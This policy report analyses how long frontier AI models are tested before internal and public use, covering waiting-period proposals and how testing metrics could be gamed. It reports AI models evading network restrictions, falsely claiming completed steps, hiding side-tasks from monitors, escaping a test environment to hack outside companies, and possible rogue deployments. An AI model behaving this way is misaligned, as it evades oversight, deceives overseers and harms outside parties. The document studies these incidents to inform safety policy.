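In early 2025 much of this was a forecast, but the evidence from 2026 is more concrete. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model sometimes got around network restrictions to download data that let it take a shortcut on its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Anthropic saw no sign that the model used the access for anything except the task, but the behavior occurred before outside testing would normally have begun.

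Worse incidents followed that summer. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag the agents' actions. Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's tests, which lacked the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that missing safeguards and too little red-teaming were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents, though he didn't name one.

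These incidents support METR's claim that a model can do damage without being publicly released. They also complicate the case for longer testing, because the damage happened during tests. More days of testing with the safeguards off give a model more time to cause similar damage.

### What companies disclose about checks before internal use

The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the best-documented check of this kind. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Staff could use those early snapshots with coding tools that let a model act without asking permission at each step. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview away from such tools for a day and gave it only to a small testing group.

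The group ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. It replayed a week of requests that staff had made to coding agents, checked whether the model was sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests, and had security specialists try to get the model to steal its own weights. The model refused. It also sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not, and it was better than its predecessor at finishing hidden side-tasks without a monitor noticing. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

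Anthropic later admitted that the review had missed the most worrying behaviours, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. A day was too short to test many of the long tasks on which such behaviour tends to emerge, and the small testing group couldn't reproduce the variety of real work. The behaviours were also rare, and Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored. A tester needs about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens once in 10,000.

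Anthropic said it would repeat the check for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the software its staff actually use. No published figure has turned up for how long any later check at Anthropic took, or any equivalent check at OpenAI. Chan's claim that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" is therefore hard to confirm or refute from public documents.

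Outside evaluators have begun to examine internal models without waiting for a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told METR how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June says that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. This work would not appear in a table of testing windows, because there was no release date to measure to.

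### How far internal models are ahead

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, data from training and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Even so, the assessment is the best public evidence of how far a lab's internal models are ahead of its products.

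According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report, the appendix lists three unreleased models from 2026. Model 2 dates from July, Model 3 from August or September, and Model 4 from September or October. 新智元 treats these as the dates training finished, but Brinsa says METR used the day each model became available to most employees. If Brinsa is right, most of Anthropic's staff had been able to use Model 2 for at least 97 days, and Model 3 for at least 36, when METR published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic may since have released one of the models under another name.

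Benchmark scores give a second measure of the lead. Anthropic combines them into an index called AECI, its version of a public index from the research group Epoch AI. Model 4 scored 178.6, against 174.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, the higher-scoring of the two public models that 新智元 compares it with. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained about 29 points a year, so a lead of 4.1 points equals roughly seven weeks of progress. At the earlier rate of about 15 points a year, the same lead would have taken 14 weeks.

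Seven weeks would matter less if the internal models were only awaiting release, but staff were using them for research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports an informal survey in which Anthropic employees estimated that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Such surveys deserve caution because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also calculated how much faster researchers would need to be for Anthropic's overall progress to double, and got a similar figure of very roughly ten times.

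Leaving out internal models also changes how fast progress appears to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the unreleased models makes a sustained acceleration much harder to deny. A record of testing windows has the same gap because it covers only released models.

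The public also learns about internal models late. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report, which described the situation as of 15 July. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. He suggests that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it was specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

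The outside review of those July models came on 5 November, 113 days after the date Anthropic's report covered. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. By the time the review was public, Anthropic had two newer models.

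Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, though METR could publish its main conclusions freely. The study also covers only one company, which invited METR in, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The public doesn't know whether the internal models at OpenAI or Google are seven weeks or seven months ahead of their released products.

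### When a release has no single date

Even if public release is accepted as the endpoint, its date can be unclear. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has two release dates, and the weeks between them may not have been spent on testing. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a post from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, attributes the delay to government restrictions. It also describes American export controls that delayed Claude Fable. Such delays lengthen the testing window even if no more testing is done.

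Updates cause the opposite problem, because a developer can change a model on its own servers without renaming it or announcing the change, which leaves outsiders with neither a release date nor a testing window. Safeguards can also change separately from the model. A correction to the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 explains that some concerns applied to "the prior version of these safeguards". Any testing of the earlier safeguards can't simply count as testing of their replacements.

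Anthropic's card covers two products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the company describes as two configurations of one new model. A test of the underlying model's capabilities may reasonably count for both, but a test of Fable's safeguards applies only to Fable. Recording one testing window per card will miss this difference, while recording one per product may count the same work twice.

The documents also have their own dates. Some cards, like GPT-4o's, come out after the launch, and others need corrections. Anthropic dated its assessment of Mythos Preview's alignment risks 7 April 2026. Three days later, it clarified that its red-teamers had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. On 25 June it changed the description of alignment risk in the Mythos 5 card's summary from "low" to "very low", to match the rest of the document. A careful record therefore needs both the launch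 date and the date of the version consulted.

### One model with four finishing lines

Mythos Preview shows how much the endpoint matters. The example below assumes that the 24-hour review began on 23 February, the day before internal use, and that the limited launch was on 7 April, the date on the card. Anthropic also mentions a small pilot with outside partners but gives no dates. The pilot must have started by 7 April, presumably after internal use began.

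No public date shows when outside evaluators received the model, so the last column uses an invented tester who got it on 10 March.

| Finishing line | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's testing group, from 23 February | Invented outside tester, from 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide internal use | 24 February | 1 day | −14 days |
| Pilot with trusted partners | Between 24 February and 7 April | 1–43 days | −14 to 28 days |
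| Limited preview | 7 April | 43 days | 28 days |
| General release | None by about 24 June | At least 121 days | At least 106 days |

The same model had either one day of testing or more than four months, depending on where the count stops. The hypothetical tester would meet the European code's 20 business days if the limited preview counts as the release. If the count stops at the start of internal use, its testing time would be minus two weeks. A negative testing time is unusual but informative, because it shows how long staff used the model before the tester had access.

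The general-release row has no final figure. *Beware delaying public deployment* noted that Mythos was still not public four months after internal use began. Fable 5 came out in June, but Anthropic calls it a new model, so its launch doesn't end the window for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic never releases Mythos Preview generally, the window will keep growing even if no one is testing the model. For a model like this, the date of the limited preview is more useful, together with the date of internal use if the developer gives it.

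### Four models in seven weeks

Frequent releases can also make testing windows overlap. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released on 18 November 2026, as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. If Google kept up that pace and gave an outside evaluator 28 days with each model, the evaluator would usually be testing more than one model at once.

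The average number is easy to calculate. Queueing theorists use a rule called Little's law, under which the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays. Four models in 49 days, each staying for 28 days, gives:

4 ÷ 49 × 28 ≈ 2.3 models under test at any moment

A team that tests one model at a time would have only about 12 days for each. METR had ten business days, or 14 calendar days, with Mythos 5.1. If the team spent even that long on each model, it would have an average of 1.1 models to test at once, so it would slowly fall behind while working for just one developer.

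The result depends on how the seven weeks are counted. If the first launch came at the start and the fourth at the end, only three intervals separate them and the average falls to 1.7. Google also may not keep up the pace for a whole year. But the calculation shows how testing windows could shrink even if testers' tools stayed the same and managers never told anyone to hurry, because an evaluator with a fixed number of staff has to divide its time among more models.

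Defenders of the labs could take this as an innocent explanation. Critics could answer that the company chose the pace, and that it could hire more testers or launch less often. An evaluator might sensibly spend 28 days on the first of the four models and a few days on each of the rest if they are only small steps, but 12 days apiece is too short if each is a real advance.

The overlap between models is larger if the count starts at internal use. Mythos Preview was used internally for 42 days before its limited launch. If a company did the same with every model and released them at Google's autumn pace, its staff would be using an average of 3.4 unreleased models at a time. Safety teams would have to monitor all of them while testing the next.

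### What a later public release would cost

Critics of using public release as the endpoint disagree about what should replace it. Some propose a fixed wait before internal use. Others think developers learn what a model is like through early, supervised use. Mythos Preview is good evidence for the second view, since monitored internal use exposed behaviour that a dozen assessments had missed. Trusted partners can then try the model on work that its developer's staff never do, and each stage adds variety that laboratory tests lack.

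This makes staged release a form of testing, and the safety of a test depends on where it happens. A lab's own systems are a risky place to learn that an agent ignores restrictions, because they hold the lab's model weights and the tools for training its next model. The AI Futures Project accepts that internal use may help a company judge a model's alignment, but would prefer the first real use to be somewhere with lower stakes. It would even have companies publicly release models that are close to automating AI research before using them for in-house research.

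That is nearly the reverse of current practice, and it follows from the group's view of how a catastrophe might unfold. In its scenario, a company lets a model with bad goals automate its research, and that model builds a more capable successor that inherits those goals. The successor may be able to fool the testers, or win the argument about whether to release it, by the time the company tests it for public release. The chance to intervene came earlier, when the company handed its research over to the first model.

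If that is right, delaying public release while research continues internally does little to reduce the danger. It also widens the gap between what the company can do and what everyone else knows about. Outside researchers have weaker models to study, the public has less warning, and more power stays with a few people. The author's rough guess is that releasing only to selected partners loses most of the benefits of a public release. The post therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

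If Anthropic kept improving its internal models at 29 AECI points a year, delaying every public release by another 28 days would add about 2.2 points to the gap between its internal and public models, which is more than half of Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5. On this argument, the 20 business days that look like good practice in a table of testing windows could leave the public further behind.

The post is tentative, and its author lists strong objections. Delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, which was Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview. The author thinks Mythos-level models pose little risk of global catastrophe and would have released Mythos soon after training. Someone who runs a hospital's computers might weigh the hacking risk differently. Public release also lets competitors use a model for their own research or train on its answers, which the author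 considers plausibly the biggest downside. The author also thinks it very possible that delaying public release could be a first step towards delaying internal use, and asks people who favour delay for that reason to acknowledge it.

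## The case for a fixed minimum testing time

No rule set a minimum length for OpenAI's safety tests, so Mira Murati could tell the safety teams that the GPT-4o launch date would not move. With a fixed minimum, OpenAI would have had to start testing earlier or launch later, and the safety teams would not have had to argue for more time.

A minimum is also easy to enforce. A regulator can check it by counting days, which is much easier than judging the quality of the tests. If the rule covers every leading developer, a company can test for a month without a rival getting ahead by testing for only a week.

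Some existing rules and proposals give testers a minimum amount of time to test a model before its public release. Others, mostly from the autumn of 2026, stop a developer from using a new model in its own research until a set period has passed.

### The European code's 20 business days

The best-known figure for testing time is 20 business days, or 28 calendar days if there are no holidays. It comes from Appendix 3.4 of the European code of practice and applies to most evaluation methods and most systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons.

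The 20-day figure can be read as a requirement or as guidance. Charnock and colleagues describe it in one passage as appropriate for most evaluations and in another as something signatories must provide. If it is a requirement, a developer that gives ten days needs to show that its case falls outside "most", whereas if it is guidance, the developer can argue that ten days suited the model, perhaps because it was a small update. The word "appropriate" does little to clarify this, since under the code it can refer to best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes".

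Signing the code is voluntary. Developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and others have to show this another way. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models. Anthropic, a signatory, released Claude Mythos 5.1 a month later, after giving METR ten business days to test it. That is half the code's figure of 20, but it doesn't by itself prove a breach, because Anthropic also tested the model in-house and a regulator would first have to decide which evaluations the figure applies to.

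Charnock and colleagues argue that more time helps testers find hidden abilities and reduces false alarms, because testers can rerun a test that seems to show a danger. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-4o's persuasion results suggests that developers have their own reason to want fewer false alarms. A longer evaluation also gives governments and customers more reason to believe a developer's safety claims.

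Charnock and colleagues say longer access burdens developers mainly by taking up staff time and delaying releases. Staff must supervise the outside evaluators and protect the company's secrets, and the few people with experience of this may be busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, as companies in other industries do, and conclude that developers can probably manage the burden.

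This argument favours longer testing, whether the choice is between one week and three or between four and eight. It doesn't show when another week stops being worth the delay, so it gives no reason to choose 20 days in particular. That number is better understood as a convention that a busy evaluator can cite.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, relies less on numbers. Charnock and colleagues say it sets "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is examining. This requirement adapts to the model better than a number does, but it is harder to enforce because the developer and the evaluator may disagree about how much access is enough. A shared standard could still make a short testing period more productive, because both sides would already know the terms and spend less time negotiating them.

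### What American rules require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Neither law set a minimum testing time when it passed in 2025, so a developer could test a model for three days and comply with both if it met their requirements.

A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 centred on a voluntary 30-day review, according to Digital Applied (2026), a business blog. That is close to the European period, but a review period can either require a developer to hold a model back for 30 days or give officials at most 30 days to raise objections. Since the review is voluntary, a developer in a hurry can avoid it either way.

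Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the order should go further and make testing mandatory for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible federal law with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. He proposes a specific number of days as part of the speed limit.

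### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which help build still better ones. AI companies have used models for small parts of this work for years. Amodei thinks that models may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement or understanding, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let them.

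He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. The proposal appears in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project.

Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter, 14-day version, half as long as the European code's period. For the first 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow.

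BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) takes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. That is probably right, though the gap isn't necessarily hypocritical. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its lead if it alone waited 90 days on every model. A law would make all the companies wait. Still, someone who believes 60 days is the safe minimum has reason to worry about 14, whatever Anthropic's rivals are doing.

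The wording of Anthropic's commitment leaves several things open:

- **The start.** Training has no obvious last day, because a developer may keep adjusting a model until release and sometimes afterwards.
- **The models.** "The frontier" could mean the best model at Anthropic or the best anywhere. A model that beats Anthropic's last one but trails Google's might or might not count.
- **The research.** Staff may use the new model for other work from the first day. If an engineer uses it to repair software that both the safety and training teams rely on, the repair may also speed up the next model.

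The commitment also requires Anthropic only to wait 14 days, not to test the model during that time. The wait is valuable because it leaves time for testing to change a decision, but someone still has to do the testing.

Two weeks would allow longer tests than Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview did. The commitment blocks only capability research, so the lab could also monitor the model's use on other work during that time and gather the kind of evidence the one-day review lacked.

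### Starting the clock with a fingerprint

A stricter proposal came out on 11 November, before Amodei's essay. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer should register each checkpoint with an outside auditor by sending a hash, a short code computed from the model's exact weights. If anyone changes the weights, the code no longer matches. The developer would have to wait a set number of calendar days after the auditor receives the hash before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The required wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90.

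With a registered hash, an auditor could confirm that the tested checkpoint and the one in use were the same file, so nobody would have to rely on the developer's word that the tested checkpoint was nearly identical to the final model. The auditor would not need to see the weights until a check was needed.

The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. The model used for comparison would change only when another model completed a wait, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule indefinitely with a series of small improvements. A minimum level of capability would exempt harmless models, and a developer that wrongly declared a model exempt would face a penalty.

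Developers could keep training a checkpoint while it waited. annawang considered blocking that too, but decided doing so would encourage developers to register fewer checkpoints. Research ideas would also pile up during the pause, and developers could apply them all at once afterward, producing a larger jump in ability.

The rule also has a drawback for safety, because it blocks all internal use except safety testing. It would have blocked the ordinary staff use that exposed Mythos Preview's behaviour. A developer could run a supervised trial and call it a test, but the more closely the trial resembled normal work, the less the rule would restrict internal use.

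Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's idea but wants a model to have been in public use for at least 90 days before it helps build its successor. He argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build the next one, because a lab that can't stop it from helping an outsider make a weapon can't trust it not to tamper with training data. Developers could take as long as they needed to prepare safeguards before release. Much of the testing would then happen during the 90 days of public use, which would expose the public to whatever the safeguards missed.

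| | Length | Clock starts | Blocked during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60–90 days at first | After training | Using the model to improve future frontier models |
| Anthropic's commitment | 14 days | After training | Research to make future models more capable |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | When an auditor receives the hash | All internal use except safety testing |
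| Patel's amendment | At least 90 days | At public release | Using the model to build its successor |

### How much a wait would slow AI down

Amodei describes the waiting period as a way to stop self-improvement from running out of control, so its effect on the pace of progress matters as well as the testing time it provides. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

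These delays are short because research continues during the wait. Staff use the best model that has already completed its own wait, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delays are longer than a single wait because the restriction applies again to each new model, and slower research delays every later model.

A simplified calculation, much cruder than the forecasting model, shows how this works. Suppose each new model would let a lab do research *s* times as fast as the previous one, and that *n* more models lie between today and superintelligence. In a wait of *L* days, the lab does work that the new model would have finished in *L*/*s* days. The total delay is then:

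delay = n × L × (1 − 1/s)

With six models, each twice as fast as the last, and a 14-day wait for each, the delay is 6 × 14 × ½, or 42 days. If each model is only 20% faster than the last, the delay falls to 14 days. If research stopped completely during each wait, it would be 84 days. The formula assumes that one wait ends before the next begins, which becomes less likely as waits get longer or models arrive faster. Overlapping waits may explain why, in Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait causes about 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, compared with 2.6 for a 14-day wait.

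Lifland made similar estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. He calls the second assumption generous, because Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. If a company could use small improvements immediately, its researchers would always have something close to the newest model, and the delay would shrink. The figures are also medians from wide ranges, so "126 days" is much less precise than it looks.

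The estimates also depend on how much AI is already speeding up research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had just moved their forecasts forward, and all of them now expected AI to surpass human researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, new models contribute less to research than the forecasters thought, so withholding one for two months matters less too.

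Critics take these small delays as proof that the periods are too short. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not produce a delay that long. At 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a one-year delay would require waiting about 174 days, and probably more, since longer waits seem to have diminishing returns. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at the 14 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop.

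Lifland is less critical. He wants a longer period, but he calls the effect of 14 days "non-negligible" and thinks a company benefits from practising. He estimates that the wait would do more than another of Anthropic's measures, which is to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. If other research continues, the training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

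However, he doesn't think a wait is clearly the best method. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a wait with a limit on the share of a company's computing power that can go to improving its models. They rate the limit as similar or slightly better, partly because it would slow research immediately. Ideally, they would use both.

The same numbers look more favourable to someone who mainly wants better testing. A 60-day wait would give safety staff two months with every major model before it influenced the next one. If the whole series of waits delayed superintelligence by only four months, the burden on a company would be modest, provided that its rivals waited too. Gould and Bostock's result is hard to reconcile with the objection that a minimum testing time would cripple AI development.

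### Costs to smaller developers

A month's delay hurts a large company less than a start-up that needs revenue from its only product. The large company can sell its existing models while the new one waits, and it already has staff who can support outside evaluators.

Lawmakers can exempt smaller firms. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them the burden, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal uses computing power instead and covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, Digital Applied reports. A computing threshold is tied more closely to the model than a revenue threshold is. It could cover a small firm that rents enough chips for one large training run, and whether that is a flaw or the intended result depends on how dangerous the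 model is.

A 60-day minimum would also strain evaluators. At Google DeepMind's autumn 2026 pace, an average of about five of the company's models would be waiting at any time, unless it launched less often, which supporters of slower development would welcome.

### Delayed fixes

Sometimes a new model corrects a dangerous fault that the developer has found in the model its staff are using. A fixed wait then delays the corrected version and leaves the faulty one in use.

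annawang includes an exemption for emergencies. If a harmful model is already causing damage, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, only to deal with that incident, and a public body would later confirm or cancel the permission. That covers a crisis but not an ordinary fault that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

The ordinary faults are harder to handle because fixing one changes the weights, and therefore the hash. Suppose testers find a minor safety problem on the ninth day of a ten-day wait. If the developer fixes it, the new checkpoint has to start again from day one, so a manager with a deadline has a reason to leave the problem alone. The rule could instead let the clock continue if the new checkpoint is sufficiently similar to the old one, as annawang mentions. But someone would have to decide what "sufficiently similar" means, and the developer would again be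 assuring outsiders that two checkpoints are nearly identical.

Anthropic's narrower 14-day commitment avoids much of this difficulty because it would still let the company use a new model to look for security issues in its internal systems. According to Constantin, Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 such issues.

### Days that pass without testing

A minimum testing time guarantees only that time passes, so developers could meet it without testing any more than before. SecureBio had about six business days of testing on GPT-5.5, within a window of three to four weeks. A rule that counted calendar days to release would have credited OpenAI with the whole window.

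A uniform minimum also doesn't account for how much testing each model needs. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of outside access to the size of the advance, with basic access for a minor update and the deepest access for a large gain in ability. The same reasoning applies to testing time. Twenty business days may be longer than necessary for a small update that scores well below every danger threshold, and far too short for a model that can work on its own for weeks. annawang expects the right testing period to grow because newer problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together or a model remembers earlier tasks, take longer to surface.

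The wait could end when the developer has met a condition, such as completing an agreed list of tests, instead of on a fixed date. This would avoid days when no testing happens, and annawang also lists it as an option. It suits the work better, but someone has to judge whether the tests were good enough to count. If that person works for the developer, the launch date can again influence the judgement. An outside judge would need the access and expertise that evaluators already say they lack.

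## How testing time could be gamed once it is watched

If outsiders judge a developer by how many days it tests, the developer has a reason to lengthen the testing period even if nobody uses the extra days. Developers already face some of this pressure, because the European code gives them a figure to reach and the Future of Life Institute asks for the longest access they have given any one evaluator. A company could qualify for the institute's top answer by giving one small group six weeks and everybody else three days.

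### What Goodhart and Campbell observed

In the 1970s, central banks tried to steer their economies by controlling the money supply, because it had moved in step with the outcomes they cared about. Once they made it a target, the relationship broke down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when it is used to control events. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Goodhart's law therefore describes a tendency and doesn't prove that any particular measure will fail.

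The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, while studying how governments evaluate social programmes. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors had taught the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores no longer measured learning and the pupils had also lost lessons.

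Goodhart's law suggests that once testing time is watched, 20 days of testing would no longer indicate the care it used to. Worse, Campbell's law suggests that the testing itself could suffer. For example, a lab might take staff off its own tests to supervise an outside evaluation that exists mainly to lengthen the testing period.

### How each measure could be stretched

The testing window is the easiest measure to inflate. Suppose an evaluator normally gets a model 14 days before release. The developer can double the window by sending an unfinished checkpoint two weeks earlier, without delivering the finished model any sooner. The extra time gives the evaluator a chance to get its software working. But a weaker checkpoint may fail capability tests that the released model would pass, which would make the release look safer than it is.

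A developer can inflate active testing time by counting every day on which the evaluator's account was open. Even when the time is counted accurately, the testing may achieve little if the developer limits how many requests the evaluator can send. Charnock and colleagues warn that such limits can leave evaluators who use a commercial version of a model with too few results to be statistically significant. The same problem can arise before release. If a fault appears once in 10,000 replies, an evaluator sending 1,000 requests a day for 28 days has a 94% chance of seeing it at least once. At 100 requests a day over the same period, the chance is 24%.

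Decision time starts when results arrive, so it depends on what counts as a result. If an evaluator sends a two-page note ten days before release and its important findings the night before, the developer could report ten days of decision time. It could also call the late findings preliminary, which would make it easier to launch first and check them afterwards. Preliminary results can mislead in either direction, as OpenAI's dispute over GPT-4o's persuasion score shows.

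A developer can also avoid a long test by calling the model a minor update. Under the access tiers that Charnock and colleagues propose, that label would affect how closely outsiders examine the model. The label is hard to check from test scores alone. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a "low-risk incremental improvement" and put its time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, compared with an estimate of 137 minutes for GPT-5. At the bottom of that range, the new model's time horizon would be shorter than GPT-5's. At the top, it would be more than two and a half times as long, a much bigger jump than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR, not OpenAI, made this judgement, and it had other evidence. But a developer with the same range and a launch date to meet could choose the reading that supported calling its model a minor update.

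A developer can also change who does the measuring without changing the measures. It can invite evaluators whose tests are ready to run and leave out those who need months to build an experiment, or it can stop publishing dates.

### What has happened at AI labs

Most of these methods resemble something that has happened, but the resemblance doesn't prove a motive. The table lists the public facts and what someone would still have to show to prove one.

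| Method | What is known | What would make it gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5 and o3 | OpenAI sent them to lengthen the window |
| Idle access | METR waited several days for OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI stalled, or presented the wait as testing |
| Low request limits | A general warning, not tied to a release | A developer set limits that it knew would weaken the tests |
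| Early preliminary report | METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 six days before release | The findings that mattered came later |
| Minor-update label | METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max more narrowly than GPT-5 | A developer used the label for a model it knew to be a large advance |
| Quick evaluators | Apollo judged that a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 would take too long | Anthropic chose its evaluators for their speed |
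| Missing dates | METR published a dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and none for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had the dates removed |

Each of the known facts has an ordinary explanation. Evaluators want early checkpoints, and companies are slow to answer questions. A developer and an evaluator have published different lengths for the same work in only one case, the testing of o3. OpenAI's figure of 15 days was no longer than METR's three weeks, so OpenAI did not pad it.

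Companies have been less scrupulous with other numbers. McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that AI companies tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. They also describe reports that give results only for models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model seem less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Benchmark scores help to sell products, so companies have been under strong pressure to raise them for years. They have had much less at stake in testing time. A clean record so far would therefore be weak evidence of how they would behave if fines or market access depended on the number of days spent testing.

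### The four-hour target in English hospitals

English emergency departments have worked under that kind of pressure. From 2004, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, a target the government lowered to 95% in 2010. Managers who kept missing it risked their jobs. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient.

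*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In 2004–05, the official share seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed by the Healthcare Commission, a regulator, said they had been seen that quickly. Inspectors had also found hospitals keeping patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time.

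The target's influence is clearest in the timing of departures. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving rose sharply just before 240 minutes and then fell. Data from a major American hospital had no such spike.

Staff might have produced the spike by writing down false times. To test this, Gruber and colleagues checked the last digit of each recorded wait. Accurately recorded waits should end in 3 about as often as in 8, and large-scale tampering would disturb that pattern. They found that fewer than 1% of records were likely to be wrong, so most of the patients really had left the department before the limit.

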